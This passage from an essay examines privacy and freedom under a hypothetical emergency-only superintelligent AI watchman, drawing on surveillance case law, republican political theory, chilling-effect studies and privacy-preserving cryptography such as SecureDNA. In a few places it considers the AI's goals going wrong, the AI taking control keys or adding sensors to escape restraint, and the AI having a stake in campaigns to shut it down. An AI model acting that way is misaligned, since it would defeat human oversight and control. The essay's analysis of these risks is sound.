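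In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court applied the same reasoning to a dog that an officer walked around a car during a stop for speeding. The Court held that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing contraband, so a method that reveals only contraband compromises no such interest. It contrasted the dog with a thermal imager that police had aimed at a house in an earlier case. The imager could also detect innocent activity, such as someone running a bath.

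Justice David Souter dissented, calling the infallible dog a legal fiction. He cited a study in which dogs gave false alerts in 12.5 to 60 per cent of artificial tests, depending on the length of the search. When a dog is wrong, officers open an innocent person's bag and learn much more than whether it contains drugs.

The Court reached a different result in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), ruling five to four that police conducted a search when they took a drug-sniffing dog to the front porch of a house. The majority relied on property law, reasoning that a visitor has implied permission to walk up to the door and knock, but not to bring a trained dog and look for evidence. Three of the five justices in the majority would also have ruled for the homeowner on privacy grounds. A detector can therefore be intrusive because of where it is placed, even if it reveals very little, which would be a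 problem for an AI with sensors in people's homes.

Some legal scholars expect machine intelligence to improve the balance between liberty and security. McGinnis and Molzberger (2014), in *A New Frontier*, list two assumptions behind this expectation: nobody has a privacy interest in hiding a crime, and machine analysis affects privacy less than human analysis does, or not at all. They add that a machine following rules leaves officers no discretion over whom to search, which would matter to people the police tend to single out.

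The dog cases only partly support these assumptions. A dog is limited both in what it senses and in what it can tell its handler. It cannot, for example, read the letters in a suitcase. An AI that read every letter and reported only plots would be limited only in what it told people. It would be like an airport officer who opened and searched every suitcase but kept quiet unless he found drugs. The reasoning in *Place* does not cover that search, because that reasoning depended on the bag staying closed.

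The European Court of Human Rights considered a closer parallel to a watching AI in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), which arose from Snowden's disclosures. The court divided bulk interception into four stages. First, an agency intercepts communications and initially retains them. Second, it applies selectors, such as email addresses, mostly automatically. Third, analysts examine the selected material. Fourth, the agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them.

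The Court held that the right to respect for private life applies at every stage of bulk interception, but that the interference grows as the process continues. If an agency intercepts messages and immediately discards them, the interference is not particularly significant. The need for safeguards is greatest once an analyst examines the content or information about a particular person. The Court accepted that states may carry out bulk interception in principle, but found that the United Kingdom had violated the right, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception.

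This approach draws on each philosophical account by treating data collection as an interference, as a control theorist would expect, but treating reading as a more serious one. It also assumes that the early, automated stages are shallow and that real comprehension begins with the analyst. A superintelligence, however, might understand more in its initial scan than any analyst could. If understanding makes an interference serious, the AI would subject everyone to the most serious kind from the start, whereas it might never get beyond the mild stages if seriousness depends on a human examining the data. The judges did not need to choose between these views because they had no such system before them.

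### Four machines that watch without acting

A smoke alarm does not reduce anyone's privacy on either account. Smoke levels are not personal information, except when they reveal that someone has burnt their food. The alarm is also not conducting surveillance by Lyon's definition, which requires attention to personal details.

An implanted defibrillator monitors its owner's heartbeat continuously and gives a shock if it detects a dangerous rhythm. It may be the everyday device most like an emergency-only AI, since it always observes, rarely acts and can do something drastic when it does. It sometimes responds to a false alarm with a painful, unnecessary shock. Many models store records and send them to a clinic. The device understands nothing, so on the access account its owner loses privacy only when a doctor reads the records, which he normally wants the doctor to do. On the control account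 nobody has violated his right to privacy, because he gave up control voluntarily. The clinic would violate that right if it passed the records to his employer without asking him.

The defibrillator's constant, intimate observation is acceptable largely because its owner agreed to it and can have a doctor switch it off. An AI that watched eight billion people would have the agreement of only some of them. A vote would not solve this on Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's definition, since people on the losing side would still lose control involuntarily. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt also accept that existing democracies constantly infringe privacy rights by collecting financial and medical records, but think this may be justified for other reasons. A defender of the AI could likewise admit the infringement and argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies it.

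Suppose an AI reads everything and immediately forgets whatever it does not report. The philosopher Adam Moore, quoted by Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, describes a closely similar case. Someone looks into another person's safe with an X-ray device but immediately forgets what he saw because he has no short-term memory. Moore, a control theorist, thinks the viewer has still violated the owner's right to privacy by crossing a boundary. An access theorist who thinks the AI understands what it reads should agree that people lose privacy, because someone who reads a diary and then forgets it has still read it.

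If an AI forgets what it reads, no blackmailer, thief or new government can later obtain a record of it. According to Macnish, loss of security can be worse than loss of privacy, so an AI that forgets could be much less harmful than one that remembers, even though both have read the same letters.

However, an AI that immediately forgot what it saw would be bad at detecting plots that unfold over months. It could not connect the nutrient broth someone bought in August with the fermenter they bought in May. To do so, it would have to keep whatever might later matter, which could be almost anything if nobody has listed the threats in advance. Immediate forgetting suits dangers that can be recognized at a glance, like a finished bomb on a workbench.

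An AI that remembers everything and stays silent would avoid this weakness. On the control account, it violates people's rights as soon as it collects the information, and staying silent afterwards doesn't change that. On the access account, the result again depends on whether the AI understands what it takes in. If it does, people lose privacy at that moment, and storing the information adds nothing to that particular loss. If it doesn't, nobody loses privacy until someone reads what it has stored.

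Either way, the archive leaves people insecure, but under Wolff's classification their situation depends on who controls it. As long as the AI keeps to its mandate, the people it watches bear the burden and, as potential victims of a catastrophe, also receive the benefit, but someone else has made the decision. Wolff's example is a legislator who never rides a motorcycle but requires everyone who does to wear a helmet. Many people would call that paternalistic, but it does not exploit anyone. If hackers or one of the founding governments seized the archive, or if the AI's own goals changed, whoever controlled it would be like the stranger with a celebrity's diary, able to benefit while others bear the burden. Whether anyone should hold such power over others, even if they never use it, is a question about freedom as much as privacy.

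The people being observed could not tell the AI that forgets from the AI that remembers, since neither would ever mention what it had read. The man in the coffee shop at least got his diary back, though he had only the stranger's word that she had not opened it. Someone who could not tell which AI was reading her messages would be wise to write them as if it would remember them.

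## Whether people are free under a watcher that rarely acts

A woman who writes her letters as if an AI will remember them has become more cautious, although nobody has stopped her from writing anything. Whether she is also less free depends on what freedom is. If it means that nobody interferes with her choices, an AI that uses force once in a decade barely reduces it. Republican political philosophers instead think a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her at will. They call being subject to such power "domination", even if the power is never used. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, associates this idea of freedom with republican Rome, the Italian city republics and the leaders of the American and French revolutions.

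### The kindly master

Pettit's basic case is a slave whose master is kind and never gives him an order. The slave can do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Ethics Matters' *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status* makes the same point with Nora and Thorvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. As a husband in nineteenth-century Norway, Thorvald has the power to decide whether Nora leaves the house, whom she sees and which church she attends, but he dotes on her and lets her choose for herself. Someone who equates freedom with non-interference would call her free, but a republican would not, because every choice she makes depends on Thorvald's goodwill.

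An emergency-only AI resembles Thorvald in having great power and leaving people alone. IEET's *Freedom*, a discussion of Pettit's work, takes up Mary Wollstonecraft's example of a wife who charms her husband but still acts only with his permission. Charm would not influence the AI, so people living under it would not need to please it, but they would still depend on its restraint.

Republicans also think that interference can leave a person free if he controls it. In a standard example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and makes her promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When she refuses to return it that evening, she is carrying out his own decision. A state's interference can likewise leave its citizens free if they control the state. Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* considers three ways of basing a state's legitimacy on people's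 will, and argues that only control by the people protects them from domination.

A treaty that set up a night watchman would not meet that standard, because people would need continuing control over the watchman. If only the founding powers could use the procedure in the night-watchman post for shutting the AI down or changing its goals, everyone else would have given up control with no means of getting it back. An easier procedure would give ordinary people more control, but it would also help a government or a group of plotters that wanted to remove the watchman.

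Pettit compares his ideal with a rival, non-subordination, whose defender thinks it brings freedom in the sense of "having no other individual as master". On that wording, people could live under an AI's power and still have no master, because the AI is not an individual. That would not help them much if the AI could decide whom to stop. The people who wrote its mandate would be individuals, though, and their decisions would bind everyone else.

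### What observation adds to power

Knowledge lets someone use power more selectively. Thorvald can forbid Nora to see her friends, but he cannot stop a particular visit that he knows nothing about. If he reads her letters, he can stop that visit and allow the others. Knowledge also changes what it means for him to do nothing, because once he has read her plans he is letting her go out, which he is not doing if he is merely asleep when she leaves.

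Pettit calls this kind of control "invigilation". The controller monitors what someone does, steps in if she is about to choose something he dislikes, and otherwise does not interfere. Pettit also calls control "virtual" when the controller would intervene only if things stopped going his way. A rider has this kind of control over a horse that is already heading home. The rider leaves the reins loose but would pull them if the horse turned off the road.

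An emergency-only AI clearly invigilates one small part of life. It monitors everyone and stands ready to stop anyone who starts making a bomb that could kill millions. The law already forbids this, and few people would miss the freedom to do it. In other matters the description fits less well. An exam invigilator watches every candidate but controls only whether they cheat, not whether they write about *Hamlet* or *Macbeth*. Similarly, an AI that would not react to anyone's choice of job, spouse or religion does not control those choices, however closely it observes them.

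A republican could answer that Thorvald doesn't mind which church Nora attends either. The examination invigilator is different because he has no authority to fail a candidate for choosing *Macbeth*, and the university would overrule him if he tried. Nobody could overrule an AI with overwhelming power, so only its indifference to people's religion would protect them.

Whether people are free therefore depends largely on whether the AI's mandate limits its power or only describes its character. A kind master can turn cruel, but an AI with the provably fixed mandate that Forethought requires could not. If the proof were sound, we could reasonably say that the AI *cannot* break up a wedding, in the sense that matters for freedom, even though its robots are strong enough. But people would then owe their protection to whoever wrote the mandate. If two governments wrote it and everyone else had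 to accept it, those governments would have imposed their will permanently.

### Freedom as a matter of probability

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think unused power takes away little or no freedom. Moen, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, describes the "pure negative" view they share with Hillel Steiner. On this view, a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her, and another person's mere power to prevent her doesn't make her unfree. In the same journal, Goldwater explains that Carter and Kramer treat the connection between subjection and unfreedom as a matter of probability, which depends on the facts of each case.

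Kramer's best-known example is a gentle giant, who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours but wants only to be left alone. Kramer thinks the neighbours lose hardly any freedom if the giant is extremely unlikely to interfere with them. The giant is a lot like an emergency-only AI, except that he doesn't watch anyone.

Carter and Kramer count the combinations of actions open to a person, so they can still explain much of what is wrong with having a master one must please. A slave who may travel only if he flatters his master is not free to both travel and speak his mind. Under an emergency-only AI, a hobbyist might be able to buy a fermenter, broth and air filters, but not to buy all three without being investigated. On this view, investigations reduce people's freedom even if they never lead to force.

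The risk of mistaken force could be very small. Suppose the AI wrongly flags one innocent person in a million each day, and three further checks each clear 99 per cent of the innocent people who reach them. It would then use force on about three innocent people a year worldwide. Over an 80-year life, a person's chance of being one of them would be about 1 in 34 million. Thorvald is far more dangerous. If he had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyrant, he would have about a 26 per cent chance of becoming one within 30 years of marriage.

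However, the figure for the AI assumes that it works as intended. If there were also a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone seizes control of it, or that its goals go wrong, during the same 80 years, that chance would be about 34,000 times as large as the figure, and the result would affect everyone at once. The AI's reliability would therefore matter far more than its occasional mistaken use of force to anyone who measures freedom by probability. Nobody yet knows how to estimate that reliability.

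Pettit rejects the appeal to probability. As Goldwater explains, Pettit thinks the connection between slavery and unfreedom is conceptual. Someone either has the status and rights of a free person or lacks them, and if she lacks them, she is under another person's control even if that person never interferes. A slave with a 1 per cent chance of punishment is better off than one with a 10 per cent chance, but both are slaves.

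One difficulty for this reply is that someone can always interfere. An army could stage a coup, and any large group of neighbours could gang up on one household. If such possibilities made people unfree, nobody would ever have been free. A republican can say that good laws make a coup very unlikely, but that appeals to probability. Or she can say that a coup needs thousands of people to cooperate, and that others could resist them. This second answer distinguishes an army from an emergency-only AI, which could act alone and could not be resisted.

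The two accounts disagree most sharply when the AI is almost certain to keep to its mandate. If there is a serious chance that it will not, Carter and Kramer also have reason to say that people living under it are less free.

### Privacy as a defence against power

Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, defends privacy as a protection against domination, though republicans have traditionally been suspicious of it because citizens might use it to avoid their civic duties. On his account, losing privacy can harm a person when someone uses the information to interfere with her, but also when nobody interferes, whether she knows about the loss or never finds out. People living under Tegmark's protector god are in the last of these situations as long as it leaves them alone. Roberts's thesis, *Privacy in the republic*, adds that people need privacy to take part in governing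 themselves, which republicans consider the best way to secure their freedom.

An emergency-only AI would have overwhelming power even if it observed no one, but people would still lose something more by losing their privacy, because observation would let the AI use that power much more precisely. It could destroy a factory or close a border without knowing anything about individuals, but if it had read an official's letters, it would also know what frightened her and what might change her vote.

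Stahl (2016), in *Indiscriminate mass surveillance and the public sphere*, objects that surveillance alone never gives anyone the power to interfere at will. Something else, such as strong constitutional rights, can almost always block the interference. Stahl argues that if a government dominates the people it watches, the problem is the lack of such restraints. This is a good objection for an ordinary government, but it does not help an emergency-only AI, because its designers would deliberately make it too powerful for anyone to block.

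Stahl's argument against mass surveillance is different and concerns public debate. Feminist groups have held meetings where women discuss their experiences without men present. The women may have no secrets to protect, but they can talk in ways they could not if men were listening. An activist group planning a campaign may likewise want to keep the government from listening. A group that cannot exclude a listener loses some control over the relationships among its members, and so over the reasoning that depends on those relationships. Stahl considers this a harm to collective rather than individual self-determination, since no individual has a right to decide who belongs to every group she joins.

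Stahl draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a state gets its democratic legitimacy from public debate whose participants set their own rules. He concludes that indiscriminate data collection that covers such debate is illegitimate in principle, and that both small and large groups need places to deliberate unobserved. An emergency-only AI could hardly provide such places, because plotters would use them too. A group with views about society can also plot an attack, as the cult Aum Shinrikyo did before it attacked the Tokyo subway.

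Stahl slightly weakens his own case by pointing out that couples sustain intimate relationships over channels they know governments monitor. If couples can speak freely while monitored, perhaps political campaigners can too. He could answer that a government is often a campaign's opponent but has no stake in a marriage. An AI that was indifferent to elections would have no stake in most campaigns either, but it would have a stake in any campaign to shut it down or change its mandate, and it would hear everything those campaigners said.

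### How people behave when they know someone is watching

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined whether people avoided reading about terrorism on Wikipedia after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. He selected 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in all, and compared the level and trend before and after the disclosures.

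Views immediately fell by more than 30 per cent. Two conflicts in Gaza had caused spikes in traffic to the article on Hamas, and without that article the fall was just under 25 per cent. English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 per cent of its traffic in the same month, so the general decline leaves about 10 percentage points unexplained. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 when the Hamas article was excluded, but the trend did not change significantly when it was included.

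Penney also compared the 30 terrorism-related articles that best suited his test with articles on less sensitive subjects. The terrorism articles lost about 26 per cent of their views, while articles on infrastructure lost 2 per cent. Articles on domestic security lost about 19 per cent in one analysis and 7 per cent in another, and neither fall was statistically significant. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on the comparison.

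The study had no true control group, because the disclosures could affect everyone. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, in which case part of the fall was a return to normal. Penney asked 415 online participants how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), which is slightly below the midpoint, though Penney considers it noteworthy.

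Other studies of the period found smaller or shorter-lived effects. According to Penney, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that protects anonymity, and found that changes in behaviour faded quickly.

People may object more to machine observers than to human ones. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments, with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants, who recalled being monitored, generated ideas under monitoring or imagined working in a call centre. Participants monitored by an algorithm felt less autonomous than those monitored by a person in three experiments, and criticised the surveillance more in three. They also performed worse in both idea-generation experiments.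 The participants did not find a machine observer more comfortable, although Posner thought machine sifting protected privacy because a computer is not sentient.

However, the observers in these experiments also evaluated people, which a night watchman would not do. In the largest experiment, participants felt less loss of autonomy and were less inclined to resist when told that the observation was meant to help them develop. The purpose of the watching might therefore also affect how people react to an emergency-only AI, although preventing a pandemic is very different from coaching a call-centre worker.

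Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, argue that workers' reactions to algorithmic surveillance also depend partly on "decontextualization", roughly the loss of context when a system judges their work from data. They draw on three waves of a survey of 435 European workers who do paid tasks online. An AI that understood people's circumstances might provoke fewer complaints about this, but it would have to know more about them.

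None of these studies involved a watcher that people trusted and that had stayed silent for decades. The Wikipedia readers had just learned that governments were secretly collecting their data, and the experiments were too short to show whether people would get used to an AI. Bostrom worries that people who think everything is on the record may become "more guarded and blandly conventional", for fear of an outrage mob or a stain on their résumé. An AI that told nobody what it heard would remove that reason for caution, if people believed it would stay silent. Even if people eventually behaved as though nobody were watching, a republican would not conclude that they were free, because a slave can also get used to a kind master.

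### Surveillance on standby

Governments might avoid most of the watching if they built the surveillance system in advance, as Bostrom suggests, in case a danger left only hours or days to respond, and used very little of its capacity until then. By his definition, having the capacity ready would be enough to end the policing part of the semi-anarchic default condition.

Standby surveillance, like an AI that waits for a call, would miss someone who worked out a method of mass destruction alone and told nobody, because nothing would prompt the cameras to turn on.

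Bostrom acknowledges that such a system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to anyone who gained control of it, and that building it is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. Sanchez objects that even if officials scrupulously obeyed the law for many years, the cameras would be hard to remove, and would be too powerful a tool if they came under the control of people who wanted to use them against the public, whether out of panic, malice or misguided confidence in their own secret judgement of the public good.

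Both accounts of freedom support his objection. For a republican, the cameras threaten people's freedom from the day they are installed, unless the public really controls them. For someone who measures freedom by probability, small risks add up. If the chance of a takeover is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one takeover in 50 years is about 39 per cent. Fifty years without a takeover would be weak evidence of safety, because that would happen about 61 per cent of the time even at this risk.

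Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system can operate. That should make a takeover less likely, but getting their permission could use up some of the hours or days available in an emergency. An emergency-only AI could authorise itself in seconds. It might never panic, and its builders might rule out malice. But Sanchez also feared people who were too confident in their own secret judgement of the public good, and an emergency-only AI would have to make such judgements.

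If nobody ever found an affordable protection against Bostrom's easy nukes, a government that switched on its cameras for the emergency would have no obvious date for switching them off and might never do so.

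## Methods for detecting threats without seeing everything else

Compulsory cameras are dangerous because, whatever their official purpose, they show everything in front of them to whoever controls them. A detector that could report a bomb and nothing else would give a hacker or a new government much less to misuse. Privacy-preserving detection aims to reveal only whether a specified threat is present. Engineers have come close to this for a few narrow purposes.

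In a 2018 talk at Effective Altruism Global, a conference in San Francisco, the researcher Ben Garfinkel explained the idea with a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who opens a bag to check for a bomb also sees the owner's private belongings. With a dog, she needs to open the bag only if the dog barks. A dog that never made a mistake would reveal only whether the bag contained a bomb, which is roughly why American courts have held that a drug dog's sniff at luggage is not a search.

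Garfinkel adds that the dog's search is easy to hold to account. The bag's owner can see the dog sniff the bag, can see that nobody rummages through it, and can hear whether the dog barks. Someone whose messages pass through a filter cannot tell what the filter is set to detect or whether it flagged anything.

He expected automation to make surveillance both more private and more accountable. Software can filter data before staff see it, for instance by blurring faces in police footage. Auditors can read its code, check its logs and measure its error rate, which they can seldom do for an officer's hunches. Software is also unlikely to misuse data for personal reasons. He says NSA staff once looked up former lovers often enough to have a name for it, "LoveInt". He conceded that AI is often a black box but thought the human brain was more of one. That is fair for a program that matches faces,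 but a superintelligence might be harder to audit than a police officer, whose thinking is at least similar to the auditor's.

Garfinkel also argued that it is possible to analyse data without collecting it. Suppose someone robs three banks and the police want to know which phones were near all three. Traditionally, they would collect a list of everyone whose phone used a cell tower near each bank, covering tens of thousands of people, and look for repeats. Garfinkel described a 2014 paper that shows how to extract only the names on all three lists, which might be one or two people. He also described a 2015 method for detecting tax fraud, which finds purchases reported by one company that do not match the sales reported by another, without collecting either company's books. He believed the Estonian government had used it.

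### Comparing two lists without showing them

The search for the bank robber is a case of private set intersection, which *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes as a way for two parties to find the items that appear on both their lists while keeping the rest of each list hidden.

Suppose an airline wants to know whether any of its passengers is on a government's watch list, but neither side wants to show the other its list. They agree on a way to turn each name into a number, and on a prime number, here 23. Whenever a calculation gives a result above 22, they divide it by 23 and keep only the remainder. Each side then chooses a secret exponent as its key, 3 for the airline and 7 for the government.

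1. The airline has two passengers, coded 2 and 3. It raises both numbers to the power 3 and gets 8 and 4 (27 leaves a remainder of 4). It sends these masked numbers to the government.
2. The government raises them to the power 7, gets 12 and 8, and returns them in the same order.
3. The government's watch list has one name, coded 2. It raises this to the power 7, gets 13, and sends the result to the airline.
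4. The airline raises 13 to the power 3 and gets 12.

The airline now sees that its first passenger, whose code became 12, matches the name on the watch list, and that the second, whose code became 8, does not. The comparison works because the order of the two exponents makes no difference, so an item coded 2 becomes 12 whichever side masks it first. Different items stay different, so masked items match only if the originals do.

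With numbers this small, either side could break the other's mask by trying every exponent. Real systems use very large numbers, for which nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponent with an ordinary computer. They also scramble each name before masking it, because masking alone preserves some relationships between codes. For example, 4 is 2 × 2, so the masked version of 4 would always be the masked version of 2 multiplied by itself.

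The method hides the rest of each list but reveals the list's length. It also doesn't limit what goes on the list. If the two sides swapped roles so that the government learned the result, it could put every citizen on its watch list and learn the names of all the citizens on the plane. Spellings must also match exactly, because a single different letter produces an unrelated number. Duddu and He mention variants that tolerate such errors, but these still compare records by how similar they look, so they can't match two descriptions that mean the same thing in different words.

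### Calculating with hidden data

Comparing lists is one use of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing it to one another. Suppose three laboratories want to know how much of a controlled chemical they hold in total. They have 5, 12 and 8 kilograms, and none wants to reveal its own stock. Each splits its figure into three random-looking shares that add up to the right amount once everyone ignores the hundreds. It keeps one share and gives one to each of the others:

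| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's stock (5) | 62 | 71 | 72 |
| B's stock (12) | 40 | 90 | 82 |
| C's stock (8) | 15 | 33 | 60 |
| Column total, without hundreds | 17 | 94 | 14 |

Each laboratory adds up the shares it holds and announces only the total. The three totals add up to 125, and dropping the hundreds gives the correct answer, 25. The individual shares reveal nothing about the size of a stock, because any two of its shares are compatible with every possible amount.

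Adding hidden numbers takes little work, but multiplying them requires further rounds of messages. With both operations, the parties can in principle carry out any calculation, including a test for suspicious behaviour. Three organisations could then each hold shares of people's data and together compute "threat" or "no threat". Nobody could read the data as long as one organisation refused to pool its shares.

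Homomorphic encryption hides data from the computer that processes it. The airline's masks have a limited form of this property. The masks of 2 and 3 are 8 and 4, and someone who multiplied these would get 32, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. The mask of 6 is also 9, because 6³ is 216, which leaves the same remainder. The person would therefore have multiplied the hidden numbers correctly without knowing either of them. Fully homomorphic systems allow both addition and multiplication, and therefore any calculation.

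When one party calculates with data that another has encrypted, usually only the party that encrypted it can decrypt the result. This works well for a patient who wants a company to analyse her scan, but poorly for catching a plotter, who would hold the only key to the result. Functional encryption would work better because it gives the party doing the calculation a key that reveals the answer to one particular calculation and nothing else about the data. People would have to trust whoever issued the keys not to issue one for a different calculation.

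A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In the standard example, a woman wants to convince a sceptic that she has coloured a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. She covers every region, the sceptic picks a border, and she uncovers the two regions beside it to show that their colours differ. Before each new round, she randomly swaps the three colours across the whole map so that the sceptic cannot piece the colouring together. If the colouring were faulty and the map had 20 borders, each round would have at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing the fault, and the chance of it going undetected for 200 rounds would be less than 1 in 28,000.

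These proofs are more useful for checking a detector than for finding threats. Garfinkel cites a 2016 paper by Joshua Kroll, which shows how an agency could prove that it still follows an approved procedure without publishing details that would help people evade it. An emergency-only AI could prove that it had run the approved test on everyone and run nothing else on the same data. The proof would not show that the test was any good or that the AI had no undisclosed sensors.

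### The five parts of structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, offer a way to find such gaps. Structured transparency means designing the flow of information so that each party learns only what an agreed purpose requires. Garfinkel is one of the paper's authors, and the name comes from Eric Drexler, who has also considered a plan much like the night watchman. The paper divides the problem into five parts and illustrates them with a letter. The last column applies them to a threat detector:

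| Part | In a letter | In a threat detector |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope hides the contents from the postal service | The machine processes people's data without being able to read it |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out sensitive details | Nobody can work out anything else from the alarms |
| Input verification | The signature shows who wrote it | The data really come from the right person or sensor |
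| Output verification | The wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it | Outsiders can check that the machine ran the agreed test |
| Flow governance | The letter travels in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination | Nobody can change the test or redirect the results alone |

Cryptographers have given much of their attention to input privacy, but it can fail to protect people if the other parts are missing. The three laboratories, for example, have input privacy but lack output privacy. Their shares hide each laboratory's stock, but A and B can together subtract their own stocks from the total of 25 kilograms and learn that C has 8. No encryption could prevent this, because C's stock can be worked out from the total they agreed to compute.

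A detector that outputs only "yes" or "no" protects people's privacy only if nobody can keep changing the question. Each answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 33 well-chosen questions are enough to single out one person among eight billion.

Differential privacy strictly limits what a statistical output reveals about any one person. It adds random noise so that changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any given output by at most e^ε, where the designer chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1.11. Trask and colleagues think this is promising for tracking an epidemic such as COVID-19, where health officials need the trend but not the names. But it cannot pick out a plotter, because with ε = 0.1 an alarm about a particular woman could be only 11 per cent more likely if she was plotting than if she was not. The fermenter example needed a factor of 10,000 twice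 over, or 100 million. Allowing that much evidence would require an ε of about 18, which would provide almost no privacy guarantee.

Verification tends to reduce privacy, because people usually check a fact by looking at the evidence around it. A driving licence proves that someone is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the doorman everything else on the card. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Giving each fact its own cryptographic signature can solve it, because the doorman then learns only that the customer is over 18.

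They also describe a "recursive oversight problem", in which an auditor who can see everything might misuse it too. Combining the methods above could let an auditor run agreed tests on hidden data and learn only the results. That would help in the case of the confiscated fermenter, where an auditor seemed to need the same private messages the AI had read. The auditor could test whether the AI had followed its rules, but would probably still need to read a message to judge whether the AI had understood it correctly.

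Flow governance is the hardest part for an emergency-only AI. Trask and colleagues suggest dividing control among several parties, each holding a key, so that no calculation can run unless they cooperate. This restrains a company or a government, which cannot simply take everyone else's keys. An AI with overwhelming power could take the keys or install its own sensors, so the cryptography would restrain it only if its builders had already ensured that it would accept the restriction. The arrangement would still keep other people from using the AI's data.

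The paper also acknowledges that a perfectly controlled flow of information can still be misused, for example if a company uses encrypted data to learn how to manipulate its customers.

### Screening DNA orders in private

SecureDNA is a free, automated system that companies can use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It compares every order of 30 or more base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, with a database of known hazards. Its developers contrast this task with making printers refuse to print banknotes. The list of hazards has to change because scientists regularly discover new biological threats, while new currencies seldom appear. The list could also be useful to a criminal, whereas a copy of a printer's anti-counterfeiting rules is of little use. And the DNA orders may be valuable trade secrets.

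The system addresses these problems with masks like the airline's. The company's software cuts the order into short pieces and masks each piece with a secret exponent of its own. Separate servers then add a second mask, using a key divided among them so that no server holds the whole key. The software removes its own mask and looks up the result in a database whose entries carry the servers' mask.

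In the toy example, if the piece is coded 2 and the company's exponent is 3, the company sends 8. Servers with the combined key 7 return 12. The company then raises 12 to the power 4, which undoes its own mask and gives 13, the same number that the servers' key gives for an item coded 2. If 13 is in the database, the order contains a listed hazard. The servers have not seen the order, and someone who stole the database would have only masked entries, which are useless without the servers' help.

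The developers have run the system on 67 million base pairs of synthesised DNA. An order that long contains almost 67 million overlapping pieces of 30 letters, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million pieces would produce about 67 false alarms. Chance alone would produce far fewer. There are 4³⁰, or about a billion billion, possible pieces, so even with a billion entries in the database, a random piece would have about a one in a billion chance of matching. False alarms are more likely with real DNA, which is not random because organisms share ancestors. Even so, a long, exact match gives a detector much stronger evidence than a loud bang or the shape of a hand.

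SecureDNA also shows how much a private detector depends on where it is placed. The screening happens at a company that already has to know what DNA the customer ordered so it can make it, and the customer has to go through that company to get the DNA. In terms of the timing condition, the system checks the order once, when checking is certain to be useful, and never has to observe the customer at home. It protects only to the extent that companies use it and customers cannot make the DNA themselves.

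### Devices that listen or measure but seldom report

Another way to keep data private is to analyze it on the person's own device and send out only a result. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) lists this method among the tools for input privacy, alongside encryption and multiparty computation. Proposals to scan private messages on people's phones would work this way.

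Since 31 March 2018, new types of car and light van in the European Union have needed a similar system called eCall, which phones the emergency number 112 after a severe crash. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2015/758* (2015), sensors in the car itself detect the crash. The call sends a fixed minimum of data and opens a voice line, so the operator can ask the people in the car what happened. People in the car can also start a call by hand.

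The regulation requires manufacturers to make sure that, before a call, nobody can constantly track the car through the system and the system's memory continually deletes its data. The memory may keep only the car's last three locations, which show where the car is and which way it was going. No outsider may access these before a call begins. Afterwards, emergency services may use the data only to handle the emergency and must then delete them. A carmaker may offer its own tracking services with the owner's consent, but eCall may not exchange personal data with them.

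*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/78*, still in force, sets uniform conditions for applying these privacy rules. Kia's *Arrangements for data processing* gives drivers the same assurance that the system constantly overwrites the car's location.

An eCall system runs whenever someone drives, but on most days it sends no information outside the car. It comes closer than any other working device to an observer that is always present and reports only emergencies. It can discard its data quickly because a crash takes a fraction of a second and can be detected without knowing what the driver did last month. Drivers also have little reason to disable it, since few people want to hide a serious crash from an ambulance. Someone plotting an attack, however, would want to disable a similar detector in his own kitchen. Designers could make tampering or silence trigger an alert, but the detector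 would then reveal more information, and every power cut would cause a false alarm.

Voice assistants are a less reassuring example. A smart speaker listens constantly for its wake word, such as "Alexa". A small program on the device makes this first check, and the speaker normally sends sound to the company's servers only after the program detects what seems to be the word. In 2020, the computer scientist Daniel Dubois and colleagues published an experiment in which they played 134 hours of television programmes twice near popular speakers. They observed up to 0.95 mistaken activations an hour. On some devices, a tenth of these lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to transmit a few sentences of conversation.

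At that rate, a household with four hours of talk a day would set off its speaker by mistake nearly four times a day. The manufacturer can tolerate this because a false activation does it little harm, while a speaker that ignored its owner would be annoying. A threat detector triggered that easily would send out so many private conversations that keeping the rest on the device would hardly matter. Privacy depends on a low false-alarm rate whatever the architecture, because each false alarm reveals data that should have stayed private.

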